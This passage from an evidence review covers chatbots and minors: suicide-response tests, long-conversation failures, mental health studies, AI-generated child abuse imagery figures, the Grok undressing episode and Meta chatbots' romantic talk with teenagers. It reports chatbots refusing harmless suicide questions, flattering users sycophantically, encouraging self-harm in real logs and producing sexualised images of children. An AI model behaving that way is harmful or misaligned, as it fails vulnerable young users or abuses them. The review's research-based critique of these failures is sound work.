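Chatbots have since become much better at responding to plain statements, an improvement that began before these tests. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* (Campbell, Babb and colleagues, 2025) put the same questions about a suicidal friend to chatbots in spring 2023 and summer 2024. In the first round, only one of three chatbots mentioned 988, the US crisis line. The later answers emphasized the line more and said more about warning signs and how to support someone in crisis.

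By November 2025, the leading general chatbots often gave suitable replies to a single clear message, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025). Its testers worked with psychiatrists at Stanford and covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teenage accounts where the companies offered them. In longer conversations, where symptoms came out gradually, the testers found that performance "degraded dramatically". The chatbots missed "breadcrumbs", signs of a crisis scattered over several messages. They offered physical explanations for psychiatric symptoms, or followed a side issue, instead of urging the teenager to get help. Common Sense Media concluded that teenagers should not use chatbots for emotional support.

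Zuromski and colleagues find that, across the research, chatbots handle explicit statements far better than they used to, but do worse when a person hints at suicide, speaks ambiguously or reveals the danger bit by bit. In one study they cite, chatbots responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time to messages that implied a risk of suicide without stating it, which is how adolescents often talk about suicide.

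Another review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026), describes an experiment in which researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times. Experts had first sorted the questions by risk. All three chatbots declined to answer the most dangerous questions directly, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones. For the questions in between, whether a chatbot answered did not reliably depend on the level of risk.

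Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (May 2026) reported on more than 3,100 exchanges with five apps designed for therapy, and found that they were often no safer than ChatGPT or Gemini. The organisation rated Wysa, one of the most popular, an "unacceptable" risk, partly because it failed to recognise psychiatric emergencies. Two others disappeared from app stores during the testing. The two apps that schools provide did better. In simulated crises, each had a trained person on the phone to the test account's guardian within 15 minutes.

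In July 2026 the same organisation assessed the AI answers in Google Search, which a child may see without opening a chatbot. CSBA's *New risk assessment of AI features included in Google Search* reports that these answers also repeatedly missed signs of a child in crisis. The institute behind both 2026 assessments takes money from industry, including makers of products it tests, although it says it has full editorial independence. This funding could make it too lenient, but it is also part of an advocacy group, which could make it too harsh.

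### Refusals and test scores

A chatbot can also fail a young person by refusing to answer. Zuromski and colleagues cite research in which many models refused harmless questions, such as what suicide is. In another study they review, only 4% of replies to suicide-related queries contained evidence-based prevention advice, which may mean that developers had overcorrected towards caution. In the experiment with 30 questions, Gemini was by far the most reluctant of the three chatbots to answer, which made it less likely to give out dangerous information but also less useful to someone with an innocent question.

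Talking to young people about suicide does not make an attempt more likely. Campbell and colleagues cite evidence that adolescents often welcome such conversations, which may even help prevent attempts. Refusing can therefore do harm, because a teenager who works up the courage to ask and gets a stock refusal may not ask anyone else. A test that counts only harmful answers does not measure this harm, since a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score.

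Standard tests, known as benchmarks, have a different weakness. They ask every model the same questions so that researchers can compare scores. According to Zuromski and colleagues, the latest models all score almost perfectly on existing suicide benchmarks, so these tests can no longer distinguish a safer model from a less safe one. Many of the questions are short, direct disclosures, which chatbots now handle best. None of the suicide benchmarks in the review was designed for young people.

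Harder or broader tests produce very different scores. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* presents KORA, a 2026 benchmark on which the average model failed nearly half of the scenarios. KORA covers 25 categories of risk to children, so the overall failure rate is not a failure rate for suicidal crises.

How a study scores chatbots' answers matters as much as what it asks them. Elbarbary and colleagues report that none of 29 commercial chatbots in one study gave an adequate response to a suicidal crisis. Zuromski and colleagues, describing the same study, say that most of the chatbots provided emergency resources but often got the details wrong. A wrong phone number is a serious fault in an emergency, but a reader who saw only the first description might think the chatbots had ignored the crisis.

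### Conversations with real users

Staged tests do not show whether chatbots make the same mistakes with real people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat histories of 19 users who reported psychological harm, provided by the users or their relatives. A language model labelled all 391,562 messages, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Two researchers also reviewed every message the model had flagged as suicidal and confirmed 69.

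The chatbots acknowledged the user's feelings after 66.2% of these disclosures. They discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%, or about seven messages. They did worse when users expressed violent thoughts about other people, discouraging violence in only 16.7% of cases. One of the 19 users died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

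This is important evidence because the conversations were real. But the finding that chatbots encouraged self-harm in one of every ten disclosures can't be generalized to all chatbot users. The team recruited people who believed that a chatbot had harmed them, many through a support group for people with that experience, and left out chat histories that showed no sign of delusions. People whom a chatbot had helped through a crisis had no reason to take part. There were also so few disclosures that one or two people could account for much of the result. The four participants who gave their ages were between 30 and 55, and most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

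In a follow-up, *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on excerpts from 18 of these users' conversations. They gave each model a real conversation up to one of the user's messages, recorded its reply, and then returned to the original log for the next message. GPT-4o facilitated harm in 6.7% of its replies, the newer GPT-5.4 in less than 1%, and one version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in 11.6%. Newer and larger models were not better on every measure, but OpenAI's improvement on this one is large.

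Conversation length still mattered. Adding 350 earlier messages to the history raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model graded the replies, and in the earlier study this method agreed with the majority of human raters only about 78% of the time. The increase is consistent with what Common Sense Media's testers saw and what OpenAI has conceded about its own safeguards.

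It is less clear why long conversations have this effect. Common Sense Media says that chatbots process each message "somewhat independently", but the program normally passes the earlier conversation to the model along with each new message, so the model usually has access to the earlier hints. Torney told the Senate that a growing history pushes the safety instructions out of the model's working memory. That could happen in an extremely long chat, though current models can probably hold several hundred ordinary messages. A model might also continue the pattern of its earlier replies, so that a long run of agreement produces more agreement. Moore and colleagues checked for this and found that it did not explain the whole effect.

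### From a dangerous reply to an injured child

When a chatbot fails a test, the result shows that a hazard exists, but it doesn't measure how many teenagers encounter it or what they do after reading the reply. None of the studies that Zuromski and colleagues reviewed followed young users over time to see whether chatbots affected their suicide risk or their use of treatment. None examined real conversations between young people and chatbots either, so even the tests that imitate teenagers rely on an adult's idea of how a teenager writes. A good score also doesn't show that a chatbot helps young people, since a reply that satisfies a psychiatrist may not help the child who receives it.

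The results also go out of date quickly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested GPT-4o in the summer of 2025, Common Sense Media tested GPT-5 that autumn, and by August 2026 Moore and colleagues had published results for GPT-5.4. A finding about GPT-4o is still relevant to a lawsuit over a death in 2025, but it is poor evidence of what ChatGPT would tell a child today, which could be better or worse.

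Zuromski and colleagues propose a study that would come closer to measuring harm. Researchers would recruit adolescents already at high risk, for instance from a hospital ward, and ask them several times a day about their mood, any suicidal thoughts and whom they had turned to for support. By comparing the answers with the participants' chat transcripts, the researchers could see what a chatbot had told someone and how that person felt in the following hours.

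## Do adolescents who use chatbots have worse mental health?

Several studies have found that young people who turn to chatbots for comfort or company tend to be more depressed than those who use them to learn. These findings are little help in judging whether chatbots make anyone's mental health worse. In the main study that followed adolescents over time, distress came before dependence on AI, not after it, but its data are from 2022. Most of the stronger evidence, including the randomised experiments, comes from adults.

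### What teenagers report

The most alarming figures come from teenagers' own reports of harm from chatbots. Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, professors of criminal justice, surveyed 3,466 US adolescents aged 13 to 17 anonymously online. According to Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, 47.1% reported at least one of 13 harmful experiences. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) add in their research review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, that 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts.

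Florida Atlantic University describes the 47.1% figure as a share of chatbot users in one place and of all the teenagers surveyed in another. *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) treats it as a share of users, which is probably right. Only 60.2% of the sample had ever used a chatbot, so if the figure covered everyone, 78% of users would have had a harmful experience. If it covers only users, about 28% of all the teenagers surveyed had one, and about 9% had the experience involving self-harm.

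The study's abstract, as reproduced in a forum post titled *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI*, says that 14.7% and 13.0% "were exposed to self-harm and suicidal messages". "Exposed" is weaker than "encouraged", because a message that mentions self-harm in order to recommend a helpline might count as exposure. But the abstract also lists "promotion of self-harm or violence" among the behaviours the survey covered, which is closer to encouragement. The survey answers also depend on how teenagers understood the chatbot's replies, and the researchers did not check those answers against chat logs.

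The 13 experiences also vary widely in seriousness. The most common was a request for personal information that made the teenager uncomfortable (32.3%), while 23.1% had felt manipulated or pressured and 17.1% said a chatbot had shared false information about them. These are good reasons to examine the products, but most are risks of harm rather than harm itself.

Boys reported many of the harms more often than girls, heterosexual teenagers more often than others, and 13-year-olds more often than older teenagers. The researchers call the finding on sexual orientation counterintuitive, since earlier work had found more risk online among LGBTQ+ youth. These groups may use chatbots in riskier ways. Some respondents may also have ticked "yes" to everything, as a joke or to finish quickly, which would inflate the figures for the rarest experiences most. If 3% of users did this, they would account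 for about a fifth of the reports about self-harm. Such answers are unlikely to explain the whole figure, though, and the reports are consistent with tests in which chatbots gave dangerous answers to teenage accounts.

### Comfort and homework

Surveys that measure mental health directly are more useful because they show that the link between chatbot use and poor mental health depends on what people use chatbots for. Nagata and colleagues describe a study of young adults in which those who used generative AI for social and emotional support had more depression and anxiety, while those who used it for learning and exploration had less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Use for social and emotional support was associated with loneliness among young men but not young women. In another study, of Chinese college students, depression was associated with using chatbots for companionship but not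 for learning.

Comparing all users with all non-users hides this difference. Abesadze and colleagues summarise a survey of 1,004 Chinese university students in which 45.8% used chatbots, and a larger share of users than non-users had moderate to severe depression. Studies that separate the purposes of use make it less likely that this result means chatbots are bad for students generally, because a product that depressed everyone who used it should also depress people who use it for homework.

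These surveys do not rule out harm from emotional use. They were all cross-sectional, so they cannot show whether chatbots deepened people's depression or depressed people turned to chatbots for comfort. The review also includes a survey of 1,003 young adults in which people at elevated risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using generative AI intensively, but it has the same limitation.

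Events at home could also produce the link, by both harming adolescents' mental health and leading them to use chatbots. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a cross-sectional study, found that adolescents who had suffered more emotional abuse were both more anxious and more dependent on AI. A child whose parents belittle them has reason to be anxious and to want a listener who won't belittle them. The researchers suggest that these adolescents may seek reassurance from a chatbot, but warn that they did not measure loneliness, social support or the adolescents' motives.

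### What "dependence" means

Many studies measure dependence on AI instead of time spent with it. This makes sense in principle, since a teenager who chats for an hour a day and can easily stop is in a different position from one who can't. But researchers disagree about what dependence is, and their questionnaires don't always distinguish problematic use from habitual use.

Nagata and colleagues suggest that doctors could use an 11-item scale developed by Goh and colleagues. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements resemble the usual signs of addiction, such as restlessness or irritability when generative AI is unavailable, or an urge to use it when there is no need. Others could also apply to a student who is content, such as looking forward to using it or making decisions influenced by it. A higher score means more dependence, but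 the published table doesn't give a score above which a teenager has a problem.

Other questionnaires are mainly about work. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* defines dependence as excessive reliance on AI for mental tasks, and measures it by how much students say they rely on AI in their studies. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* used a scale that covers insecurity without AI, a need for its reassurance and competitive pressure. More dependent students were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, and less avoidance predicted less anxiety. The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that their scale may partly identify students who are engaged with their work. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on "problematic" AI use, includes a study that applied a psychological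 theory of love to conversations with ChatGPT.

A figure for how many teenagers are "dependent on AI" means little without the survey questions used to produce it. A boy who is in love with a companion chatbot and a girl who feels unable to write an essay without ChatGPT might get the same score, but they probably need different help.

### Which comes first?

To find out whether dependence leads to distress, researchers have to follow the same people over time. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) did this with Chinese schoolchildren in *AI Technology panic*. Theirs is the only such study of adolescents that Nagata and colleagues describe in their section on mood and anxiety, and no other of comparable size with minors seems to have appeared since.

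In the spring of 2022, 5,057 students filled in paper questionnaires that teachers handed out in class, and 3,843 of them did so again that autumn. Their average age was about 13. The questionnaires included standard measures of depression and anxiety, and a five-item scale of AI dependence that the researchers had adapted from scales for smartphone addiction. In one item, students reported whether they had tried and failed to spend less time on AI.

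The researchers analysed the answers with a cross-lagged model, which uses measurements of two things at two points in time. They tested whether, among students who were equally dependent on AI in the spring, the more depressed had become more dependent by the autumn. They also tested whether, among students who were equally depressed in the spring, the more dependent had become more depressed. If only one of these links appears, that is some evidence about which problem comes first.

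| Measured in spring | Outcome in autumn | Strength of link |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | AI dependence | 0.104 |
| Anxiety | AI dependence | 0.078 |
| AI dependence | Depression | 0.018 (not statistically significant) |
| AI dependence | Anxiety | 0.018 (not statistically significant) |

The first figure means that students whose spring depression score was one standard deviation higher scored about a tenth of a standard deviation higher on dependence in the autumn, which is a modest link. One standard deviation in depression is roughly the gap between an average student and one more depressed than 84% of the others. Using AI to escape problems or to feel less alone accounted for a small part of the link, while using it for entertainment or information accounted for none.

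The results support reverse causation, but they do not show that AI dependence is harmless. Based on the published figures, the link from dependence to later depression could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.01 and 0.045, so a small harmful effect remains possible. Huang and colleagues also say that AI may help relieve emotional problems in adolescents, but their data do not support this, because dependence did not predict less depression either.

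With only two waves of data, the model also cannot separate lasting differences between students from changes within one student, which is a well-known weakness. An unhappy home, for example, could keep a child's mood low all year while gradually pushing them towards AI. In the model, the child's growing use of AI might then look like an effect of depression. Huang and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and the family's social standing, but not for conditions like an unhappy home.

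With three or more waves of data, researchers can compare each child with that child's own average. Palo Alto University's *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* describes a study that did this for social media use among nearly 12,000 US children. Depressive symptoms were higher in the year after a child's use rose above its usual level, but depressive symptoms did not predict later use. This is the opposite direction from the Chinese result and a reason not to assume that unhappiness always comes first, although it is not evidence about chatbots.

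The time between waves also affects what a study can detect. If a chatbot made a student miserable for two weeks in May, an autumn wave could miss it, and a slow effect on friendships might take years to appear.

The biggest problem is the age of the data. "AI" in this study included service robots and voice assistants such as Siri, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022. According to the paper, students read a definition that named ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot, but neither existed that spring, so either the quoted wording or the dates must be wrong. If the dates are right, most of the students were describing products far less capable of holding a personal conversation than today's chatbots.

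The researchers counted students as dependent if their answers averaged above 2 on a four-point scale, and reported that dependence rose from 17.14% in the spring to 24.19% in the autumn. Since 1 meant "strongly disagree" and 4 "strongly agree", a student who mildly disagreed with four of the statements and mildly agreed with the fifth would count as dependent. The rise may be real, but the threshold is too low for either figure to show how many students had a serious problem.

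The study is therefore decent evidence that troubled adolescents are drawn to AI, but we can't infer much from it about how a 2026 chatbot affects them. Nagata and colleagues rely on it too heavily. They write that "across studies" symptoms precede heavy use more consistently than the reverse, but they cite only this study, and elsewhere they describe its outcome as dependence on generative AI.

### Studies of adults over a year

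Newer studies that follow people over time do cover modern chatbots, but their participants were adults. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months, and its results depended on how it measured loneliness. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation on a single question about it. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

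Both could be happening. Someone who feels cut off might start talking to a chatbot and then feel more isolated, while the measure of their relationships, which changes more slowly, stays almost the same. But a single question is a noisier measure, so the evidence that chatbots increase loneliness is weaker here than the evidence that disconnected people seek out chatbots.

Character.AI users are of special interest because of the deaths described earlier. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 of them, and 439 of those again about a year later. All were at least 18, and the median age at the start was 27. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them at the end, to confide in them and to treat them as companions.

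The paper's subtitle says that sustained companionship "predicts" lower well-being, which is stronger than the results justify. Early use had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. It did predict later use, which was associated with lower well-being, but the indirect links were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 of a standard deviation. The evidence is weakest for the step from later use to lower well-being, because Zhang and colleagues measured both in the same survey.

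The researchers propose that chatbots replace time with other people. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the end of the year spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether it had fallen. Someone whose friends had moved away might also see fewer people, and as a result feel worse and use chatbots more.

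The study also lost 63% of its original participants, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. The heaviest users and the people with the highest well-being were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction helps only as far as it captures the reasons people dropped out.

A shorter study, *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, found that students who felt more supported by chatbots were slightly less lonely at the next survey. But they were also more anxious about dealing with people, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness later. The researchers warn that socially anxious students may simply be more inclined to look for support from AI.

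### Randomised experiments

An experiment can avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning participants to different chatbots, so that the groups are alike on average in everything else, including home life and earlier depression. But this works only for the factor that is randomly assigned, and the best-known experiment did not assign how much people used the chatbot.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used it more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is the finding that critics of chatbots usually cite, but it is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. The trial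 also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier than they would be without it.

People randomly assigned to have personal conversations with the chatbot became slightly lonelier than those assigned to open-ended conversations, but they tended to become less emotionally dependent on it. The second result doesn't fit the simple idea that intimacy with a chatbot makes people dependent on it.

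*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises another trial, which did have a comparison group that did not use a chatbot. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the experiment ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

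This is useful evidence that a few weeks with a companion does not harm the average user. However, a trial of this size would probably miss any effect smaller than about 0.4 of a standard deviation, and three weeks of assigned chatting differs from a year-long private attachment. An average of zero may also hide differences between users. People who wanted social connection were more likely to see the chatbot as human-like, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with other people.

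Experiments on sycophancy come closer to identifying a specific mechanism. In the experiment with 3,000 people described at the start, uncritical affirmation lowered people's satisfaction with their social lives offline. Nagata and colleagues also cite a 2026 *Science* paper by Cheng and colleagues, in which a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people more convinced they were right and less willing to accept responsibility in a conflict with someone else. Because the researchers controlled the chatbot's behaviour, these results are much better evidence of cause than the surveys are.

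They concern attitudes and relationships, not depression or self-harm. Someone who stops apologising could plausibly lose friends and become unhappy, but a single conversation can't show whether that happens.

None of these experiments was designed to study minors. Teenagers might react more strongly because they care more about approval, or they might treat a chatbot as a toy and lose interest sooner. Researchers could test this without giving a companion to any child who has none, by recruiting existing teenage users and randomly assigning some of them to a less flattering version or to a month without the companion. Better measures of use would also help, since most studies rely on what people remember. Maheux et al. (2026) recorded what young people in the US typed into generative AI, but say that researchers still need to pair such records with measures of well-being.

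### Evidence that chatbots help

The evidence of benefit has many of the same faults. Most young people who ask a chatbot for mental health advice call it helpful, but they may be rating how pleasant it was. In a 2024 survey by Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3% said that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. If accurate, that is an important benefit. But the figure is self-reported, like the 14.7% in Hinduja and Patchin's survey, and anyone who discounts one for that reason should discount the other. The Replika survey also left out people who had tried the app and given up.

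Chatbots should often be compared with no help at all, rather than with professional care. McBain and colleagues note that 18% of US adolescents aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in the past year, and that 40% of those received no mental health care. Even mediocre support could be worth having if it reached them, as long as it did not keep them from something better.

Trials of chatbots built for therapy or health advice are the strongest evidence of benefit. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 randomised trials with 29,637 participants. On average, the chatbots reduced distress by 0.35 of a standard deviation, which means a typical person given a chatbot was less distressed than about 64% of the comparison group. Depression, anxiety and stress all improved, but the effects on positive mood and confidence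 were limited.

That benefit is real, but it is limited evidence of how ChatGPT affects a 14-year-old. The review covers "adolescents and young adults", defined as people aged 15 to 39, and a trial could qualify if its participants' average age was in that range. The most reliable results came from chatbots that choose from prepared replies, all of which a clinician can check in advance. For generative chatbots, Feng and colleagues found the overall evidence inconclusive, and their search ended in January 2025.

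The choice of comparison also affects the result. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, describes the first trial of Woebot, in which college students used the chatbot for two weeks. Their depression fell about 0.44 standard deviations more than that of students given only information, while anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups. Some of that gain could have come from daily attention and the expectation of feeling better. Across all 14 studies, depression consistently fell in the short term, but the findings on anxiety were mixed.

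The improvement may not last. Zhong, Luo and Zhang (2024) pooled 18 trials of therapy chatbots and found modest reductions in depression and anxiety, which were largest after about eight weeks. Three months after treatment, they found no substantial effect on either. A short-lived improvement can still be worthwhile, especially for someone on a waiting list, but it is weak support for using a chatbot in place of a therapist.

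Developers have only begun to test newer systems on young people. *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot* (Pinna, Galletta and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 Swiss university students who used the chatbot enough for the researchers to analyse. One point in the chatbot's favour is that use peaked late at night and early in the morning, when a friend or counsellor is least likely to be available. But the study had no comparison group and excluded students with severe depression or any sign of self-harm, and some of the researchers work for the company behind the app.

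*Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) tested a treatment chatbot built on GPT-4o. Clinical experts judged how well it delivered the therapy, but the patients were artificial users, so the study could check whether the chatbot followed the method but not whether any young person got better.

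## What sexual harms to minors involve AI?

Anyone who makes or shares a realistic sexual image of a real child wrongs that child, whether or not the child later becomes depressed. This makes the harm easier to establish than damage to someone's mental health from a chatbot, which is hard to prove. People disagree about how common this image-based abuse is, how much of the blame the companies behind the tools share, and how much of the abuse would have happened without AI.

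AI is involved in three kinds of sexual harm to minors. People use it to make sexual images of children, some chatbots have sexual or romantic conversations with minors, and offenders use AI to groom or blackmail children. The evidence is much better for images than for the other two.

### Fake images of real children

A "nudify" app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude and takes no skill to use. The *2025 CyberTipline Report* from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) finds that the people who use these apps against minors are often the victims' classmates.

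Other offenders start from images of past abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to have them removed. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* describes subscription sites where customers could generate pictures of particular children, some clearly based on known victims. Survivors can therefore find new images of their abuse in circulation years after it ended.

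### What a "report" counts

US companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to NCMEC's CyberTipline once they know about it. A report is a tip, so it doesn't correspond to one child or one image. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 AI-related reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. One company submitted most of the 2025 reports.

| What the AI-related reports of 2025 concerned | Number |
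|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of its AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | Over 7,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and typed a prompt to try to generate it | Over 30,000 |
| Users who used AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, with no text prompt | Over 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | Over 3,000 |
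| Some link to AI, but too little detail to tell what | Over 133,000 |

Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains how Amazon's checks of its training data against a database of known abuse images led to a public scare. The CyberTipline form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked for many reasons. In the first half of 2025, Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports, and The New York Times wrote of a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Amazon later said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It had also set its scanner to flag doubtful matches, so many of the files may not have shown abuse.

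The reports were of little use to the police either, since they did not include the file or its source. Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information to make its reports usable, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

Companies other than Amazon, together with the public, filed about 105,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 and, by subtraction, roughly 300,000 in the second. Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that there had never been a massive increase and that reports of AI-generated abuse material were "very low-volume", which looks too reassuring given these full-year figures. But NCMEC makes the problem sound more clear-cut than it is when it counts 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI abuse material. About 145,000 of these are the cases with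 no text prompt, where it is harder to tell what the user wanted the AI to do.

Counts of images are more informative. NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that submitted files had flagged only about 11,000. Even the larger figure is small compared with the 61.8 million files of all kinds that companies sent in 2025 alone.

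The IWF's analysts also assess each image themselves. In 2025 they identified 4,586 realistic AI-generated abuse images, about 1% of all the abuse images they acted on. The number of AI videos grew much faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). The report puts 65% of these videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other abuse videos.

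IWF analysts found 6,310 AI images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). The monthly rate had therefore nearly tripled. These figures are minimums and depend on where the analysts look. The IWF says its analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim it depicts, so they probably record some AI images as photographs.

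### How many children are affected?

By the end of 2025, NCMEC knew of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated abuse images. In many cases the offender was someone in the child's life who had direct access to them. In Britain, minors can report sexual images of themselves to the Report Remove helpline. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026) counts 397 reports in 2025 in which the child believed that at least some of the images were fake, and 420 in the first half of 2026. Analysts confirmed that the images in 268 of those 420 reports were illegal, but the only evidence that they were fake is the child's word, and some may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI.

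Surveys suggest far more children are affected. Thorn, a US organisation that campaigns against child sexual abuse and sells software to detect it, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in late 2024. About one in 17 said someone had made a fake nude of them. If that rate held nationwide, it would mean more than a million people. In early 2026 UNICEF estimated from surveys in 11 countries that at least 1.2 million children had been victims within a year.

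Both estimates rely on what young people reported, so careless answers may have inflated them. They also miss victims who never learn that an image exists. The true number is very likely at least in the thousands and could well be in the millions, but nobody has measured it precisely.

### The Grok episode

In late December 2025, xAI released a feature that let X users edit photographs with its chatbot, Grok. People could reply to a stranger's picture with an instruction such as "remove her clothes", and SpaceDaily reports that large numbers of fake sexual images followed.

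The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The group examined a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled its results up to the 4.6 million that Grok had produced, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The sample must have contained about 100 images of children, so sampling error alone could put the estimate off by about a fifth in either direction. According to Red Hot Cyber, a language model sorted the images, and people then checked each one it had identified as showing a child. This should have removed most false alarms, but it would not have corrected for children the model missed.

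"Sexualised" images are a broader category than illegal abuse material. Elon Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. That could be true even if the estimate is right, because a picture of a child in a bikini can be sexualised without showing nudity.

X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026 and restricted its use for digitally undressing real people on 14 January, although the separate Grok app reportedly still allowed this. Several countries banned Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission opened its own later that month.

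Ofcom is examining whether X took adequate steps to protect people in Britain from illegal content and whether it reassessed the risks before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). It does not have to show that Grok injured anyone. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that the regulator called X's restrictions a "welcome development" but continued its investigation. Ofcom's *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request, says that it had issued no contravention notice to X or xAI. The law requires Ofcom to make a provisional decision and let the company respond before any final one, which is fair to the company but slow compared with a feature that can produce millions of images in days.

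### Chatbots that flirt with minors

In August 2025 Reuters disclosed an internal Meta document with rules for the company's chatbots. According to Nguyen, Meyer and Levine's *AI Companions & Harms to Children*, the rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with minors. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine, but said the examples in it were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them.

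That reply is hard to reconcile with the approval. Because the permission was in writing, Meta could not blame an unpredictable model, as a company usually can when a chatbot misbehaves. However, the document does not show how often the chatbots had such conversations with minors.

US Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and 44 state attorneys general warned AI companies that they would be held accountable for their decisions on child safety. Two weeks after the Reuters article, Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic talk with teenagers. In January 2026, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

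Tests suggest that the problem also occurred in practice. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots had engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the tests manufactured and said that sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' replies to under-18s over 30 days, but it restricted its main assistant anyway. Later that year two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, spent 50 hours talking to Character.AI chatbots from children's accounts. They recorded 669 harmful interactions and classed 296 of them as grooming or sexual exploitation.

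Adults looking for sexual replies will get them more often than most teenagers do. But the accounts were registered to children, so neither company could say it thought the user was an adult.

Some of the evidence given to Congress is weaker than it sounds. In testimony printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2026), the campaigner Dawn Hawkins cited an analysis of more than 35,000 Replika reviews as finding "22% persistent sexual behavior". The researchers calculated that percentage from about 800 complaints they had selected as relevant, so it does not show how common the behavior was among reviewers or users in general.

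Sexual talk between a chatbot and a minor is also less clearly wrong than an abuse image. An adult who talked this way to a 13-year-old might be committing a crime, but a chatbot has no intentions, and no good study shows how such conversations affect teenagers. One can still hold that a company should not supply them, just as many countries keep pornography from children without proof of injury in each case. A parent who blames the chatbot for a child's later breakdown is making a further claim, which needs the same evidence of cause as in any other mental health case.

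### Grooming and blackmail

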